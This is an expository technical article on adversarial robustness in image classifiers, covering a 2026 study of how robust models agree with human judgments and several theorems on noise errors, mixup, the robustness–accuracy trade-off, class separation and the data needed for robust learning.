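Adversarial training is meant to stop a network from changing its answer when people would not change theirs, so it might make networks classify more like people, even on images very unlike the training photographs. In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using pictures that two robust models classify differently.

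The pictures came from BigGAN, an image generator, guided by a search program that repeatedly varied the generator's input and kept the most promising results. The program looked for images that two models would confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". It used only the models' outputs, so masked gradients could not affect the search. The resulting 1,008 pictures covered every pairing among four ImageNet models and among eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

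The table gives each model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and its agreement with people on the pictures built to split it from another model:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |

Ten people saw each picture, and the majority choice of the other nine predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. Even on pictures that all ten people put in the same class, the models agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. When Reznik and colleagues took account of how confident people and models were, they found a weak match for the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and no significant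 match for the others.

The 50% is partly a result of how the pictures were made. For every picture, two models gave opposite answers, so any person's choice matched exactly one of them. The four percentages therefore had to average about 50%, however people answered. But one model could still have matched people much better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the models, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9%. With real people, none of the four models consistently matched their choices when two models disagreed.

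On pictures built to make other models disagree, the four models agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust models that were not used to make the pictures agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is better evidence of a general difference between robust models and people than the results near 50%, which come from pictures chosen to expose each model's peculiarities.

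Reznik and colleagues attribute the gap to the way adversarial training works. It penalizes wrong answers within a small distance of the training photographs but doesn't directly specify where the boundaries between classes should lie further away. A network can therefore do well in training and still have boundaries where people would not put them.

Among the 17 extra models, neither clean nor robust accuracy correlated significantly with human agreement. This is weak evidence that accuracy and agreement are unrelated, because with 17 models a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be significant, and all 17 came from the top of the leaderboard. The comparison also includes no ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training made these models agree more with people. Earlier work that Reznik and colleagues describe suggests that adversarial training can have this effect, because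 people tended to agree with the robust model on small images designed to make a robust model and an ordinary one disagree.

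## What the mathematical arguments predict

Experiments show which training methods raise robust accuracy, but often not why. Several theorems offer explanations, but each covers classifiers or data much simpler than real networks and photographs, so its value depends on how well its assumptions carry over.

### Noise errors and the nearest adversarial example

A classifier can label 99% of the noisy copies of an image correctly and still have an adversarial example very close to that image. Ford and colleagues worked out how close for a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary between two classes. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can push the image across it. That part is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If the boundary lies at an ℓ2 distance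 d, then

error rate = Φ(−d/σ), so d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(error rate)

Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 away. A typical noise pattern on a CIFAR image has a length of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5, about 24 times that distance.

The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls:

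| Error rate in noise, σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

To withstand the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a linear classifier could mislabel at most about three in ten million copies of an image with added noise of σ = 0.1. The linear cat-and-dog classifier used earlier falls far short. Its boundary is 0.29 from the cat picture, so it mislabels about 0.2% of the noisy copies, and a signed step of just over 1.3/255 always makes it mislabel the picture.

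Training on noise does not bring error rates anywhere near that low. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Another network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, mislabelled at least 0.1% of noisy copies for about 40% of the test images. The formula implies that each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

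Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several of them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most. Its errors were further away than predicted, though PGD may have missed closer ones. The prediction can also be off for single images. For one CIFAR-10 picture, the network labelled 0.21% of noisy copies "frog" at σ = 0.04. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.11 (the paper prints 0.081, apparently by mistake), and PGD found one at 0.159.

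A related theorem holds for any classifier, but it concerns the noisy copies and not the clean image. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The proof expands the set of all errors by the same distance in every direction. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, of sets with the same initial probability, one with a flat boundary gains the least as it expands. With 1% error at σ = 0.1, a flat-sided set contains half of all noisy copies after expanding by 0.23, so any other error set expanded by that distance contains at least half. In Ford and colleagues' measurements, all five networks came close to this limit.

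The theorem sets no such limit for the clean image. A classifier that is right everywhere within a distance of 3 from the image and wrong everywhere beyond would withstand every attack at 0.5. It would still mislabel nearly every noisy copy at σ = 0.1, because nearly all of those copies lie more than 3 away. For clean images, the link between errors under attack and errors in noise depends on boundaries being nearly flat.

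### Mixup as a penalty on gradients

*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* gives a mathematical reason for mixup's gains under one-step attacks. The proof first removes the blended labels. A picture that is 60% dog and 40% cat, with a label in the same proportions, has the same average loss as one labelled "dog" 60% of the time and "cat" 40% of the time. Mixup is therefore equivalent to moving each training image x part of the way towards another training image r while keeping x's label:

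x → x + a(r − x)

The fraction a is random. It averages one third when all mixing weights are equally likely (α = 1) and one seventh when α = 0.2.

The next step is a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near x by its slope and curvature. The proof assumes two classes and images centred so that their average is zero. It also assumes a network built from straight-line pieces, whose output f(x) equals ∇f(x)·x, and correct labels on all training images. Mixup then adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. If p is the predicted probability of class 1 and y is the true label, 0 or 1, the first penalty is

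(average of a) × |p − y| × |∇f(x)·x|

The second grows with the square of the gradient. Expanding the loss under the worst change of ℓ2 length η produces two very similar terms:

η · |p − y| · ‖∇f(x)‖ + (η²/2) · p(1 − p) · ‖∇f(x)‖²

Matching the terms shows that the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate adversarial loss when

η = (average of a) × ‖x‖ × |cosine of the angle between ∇f(x) and x|

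Training that lowers the mixup loss therefore also lowers a ceiling on the loss under attacks of length η.

For a linear classifier, ‖x‖ times the cosine is exactly the distance from the image to the boundary. With α = 1, the bound covers attacks that move the image up to a third of the way to the boundary, and with α = 0.2, up to a seventh. If the boundary is 0.29 away, the bound with α = 1 covers changes of up to about 0.10, and if it is 0.03 away, changes of up to 0.01. Attacks within the bound cannot change the predicted label of a correctly classified training image. The theorem does not show that mixup moves the boundary further out. For a neural network, the approximation also fails where the slope changes between the image and the boundary, and a many-step attack can exploit those changes.

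The evidence for the assumptions comes from very small problems. The numerical check of the Taylor expansion used a toy dataset of points in a plane, where the approximate and true losses stayed close. Moving a photograph a third of the way towards another is a much larger change. A radius that holds for every image has to use the lowest cosine. In a small network trained on 100 random points, that value rose from about 0.00002 to 0.06, while several points had values above 0.8.

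The paper limits its conclusion to small attacks, mostly single-step ones, so the theorem is consistent with mixup's near-total failure against ten-step attacks on ImageNet. The paper does not settle whether adding mixup to adversarial training would help against stronger attacks. Rice and colleagues had tried this combination in 2020 and found almost no gain.

Yoo and Yoon's 2025 theory of flat minima covers augmentations in general, but it does not give mixup or any other augmentation a useful guarantee against attacks. Their bound on the error rate for altered images includes the term

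max over sets A of |P(clean image is in A) − P(altered image is in A)|

This term measures how easily someone could tell the two kinds of image apart, and is at most 1. If A is the set of all clean images and contains no attacked images, the term equals 1 and the bound allows 100% error. Their theorem on flatness is also a weak guide to practice, because it compares the sharpest minimum possible with augmentation to the sharpest possible without it, and training may find neither.

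### A dataset that forces a trade-off

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some data no training method can avoid this. Their artificial dataset has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Many weak features each have an average of ηy and a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

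With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless on its own. But their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean to −0.03y, which makes the same rule wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is ±1, so a change of 0.06 does not flip its sign.

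The theorem applies to every classifier, including those that combine the features in complicated ways:

if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δ · p/(1 − p)

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
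| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The proof relies on two cases that look identical to the classifier. In the first, an example of class +1 has a correct strong feature, but the attacker has shifted its weak features to look like those of class −1. The second is a clean example of class −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier must answer +1 to be right in the first case and −1 in the second.

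The strong feature is wrong in 5% of clean examples. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most 1% of all clean examples, so it must follow the weak features in at least 80% of the cases where the strong feature is wrong. Under attack, the same conflict between strong and weak features arises in 95% of examples, but the weak features are now wrong. The classifier can therefore be right in at most 20% of that 95%, or 19% of all examples. If some of its clean errors fell on other examples instead, its maximum accuracy under attack would be lower.

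More training data cannot remove this limit, which comes from the data's distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that ordinary training of a standard linear classifier on such data gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak features, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 95%. An augmentation that leaves the weak features informative does not lead ordinary training to drop them.

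Their experiments on CIFAR-10 went in the predicted direction. Each row gives robust accuracy at the budget used in training:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | not applicable |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

At 8/255, making half of each training batch clean raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%. In a simpler test, Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate handwritten 5s from 7s using only the pixels most strongly related to the label. That classifier was more robust than an adversarially trained one that used every pixel, even though its own training included no adversarial examples.

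These results are consistent with the theorem, but a shortage of data or a poor training method could also lower clean accuracy. Much of the loss in the table seems to have been avoidable, since Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255 in 2024, far above the last row on both measures. A trade-off may still exist at higher accuracies, since nobody knows how closely CIFAR-10 resembles the artificial dataset.

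### Whether real classes are far enough apart

The trade-off theorem needs classes that overlap once an attacker has moved the examples. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real image classes do not overlap in this way. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest two images with different labels:

| Dataset | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair | Usual budget |
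|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. In every row, the distance is more than twice the budget.

Yang and colleagues then proved that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect accuracy under every attack of size up to r. This classifier finds the possible image closest to its input and outputs that image's class. If a cat picture is changed by less than r, it is still less than r from the original cat picture and more than r from every possible dog picture. For the CIFAR-10 training images, the theorem gives r = 0.106, or 27/255.

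Applying the theorem requires knowledge of every possible cat and dog, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap but expect closer pairs to be rare. Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data would also pass the separation test, even though no classifier for that data can be both highly accurate and robust. Among 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, the closest two from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, while twice the attacker's budget is only 0.12. With so many features, two random examples nearly always differ a great deal in at least one, whether or not their classes overlap. The measurements therefore cannot rule out a trade-off for photographs.

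Their training results are better evidence that current methods are at fault. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% robust accuracy on its training images and 43.5% on test images, under ten-step PGD. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed such gaps. It raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.1% to 63.2% on SVHN. It did not improve plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy was 43.1% with dropout and 43.5% without it.

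*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work on new images. It uses networks whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs, and measures robustness with proven lower bounds, which masked gradients cannot inflate.

Wang's 2026 defence replaces a network's last layer, which Wang blames for part of the trade-off. When an image's internal features shift, a weighted sum usually changes by a larger percentage than a distance does. Wang argues that this makes weighted sums better at separating classes but easier to attack. However, the percentage change in a score does not determine how small a change can cause an error. A classifier that chooses the nearer of two class centres has a flat boundary, and a weighted sum with a suitable constant can reproduce that boundary exactly. The argument may help explain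 how particular networks behave, but it does not establish a limit on what classifiers can achieve.

### How many images robust learning needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that a dataset can be large enough for high clean accuracy but much too small for robustness. The proof uses two classes whose average inputs are θ and −θ, with Gaussian noise added to every input.

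Suppose each example has 3,072 values, each entry of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.7. A classifier can compute a weighted sum using the values of a single labelled example as weights, with their signs reversed if that example is from the negative class. For new examples of the positive class, the sum averages about 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 800, so clean error is far below 1%.

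Every weight in this classifier is mostly noise, and the attacker can exploit the noise too. The weights have an average size of about 3.06. An attack that changes each input by 1/3 lowers the sum by

3,072 × 3.06 × 1/3 ≈ 3,130

which cancels the whole signal and causes errors on about half of the examples. Averaging 55 training examples reduces the noise in each weight to about 0.5 and the average size of a weight to about 1. The same attack then lowers the sum by only about 1,030, leaving roughly 2,040 with a standard deviation of about 230, and errors almost disappear.

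The number 55 is the square root of 3,072. In general, if d is the number of inputs and the noise is at the highest level that still lets one example suffice for clean accuracy, the number n needed for robustness satisfies

c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ C · ε²√d

where c and C are constants and ε is a fixed budget of at most 1/4. The lower limit applies to every learning method, however much computation it uses. With too few examples, even the best estimate of θ has only small entries. If they are all below ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from examples of one class and add it to those of the other. Given what the examples reveal, the two classes then look identical, and no classifier can beat guessing. The same change works against every learning method, which may help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

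The extra examples are not always necessary. Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every input is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each altered input to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that includes the rounding needs only one example for robustness too. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding-like first layer greatly reduced the number of images needed there. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

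They then trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

Extra photographs help in adversarial training, as the theorem would suggest, and they do not need human labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into two parts, one measuring whether predictions are right on clean images and the other whether they stay the same under attack. Measuring the second part requires no labels, so unlabelled images can reduce it. This fits the gain that Rice and colleagues obtained from extra photographs without human labels.

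A generator trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images adds no independent examples, and the theorem treats the generator and the classifier trained on its output as one learning method with 50,000 examples. The theorem's lower limit therefore still applies, and the large gains from generated images show that earlier adversarial training had not extracted all the useful information in the original 50,000.

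More data does not necessarily close the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that for Gaussian and two-valued data, additional examples can widen this gap before narrowing it. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that more data can also lower a robust model's clean accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' transformer experiments on CIFAR-10, however, generated images raised both clean and robust accuracy.
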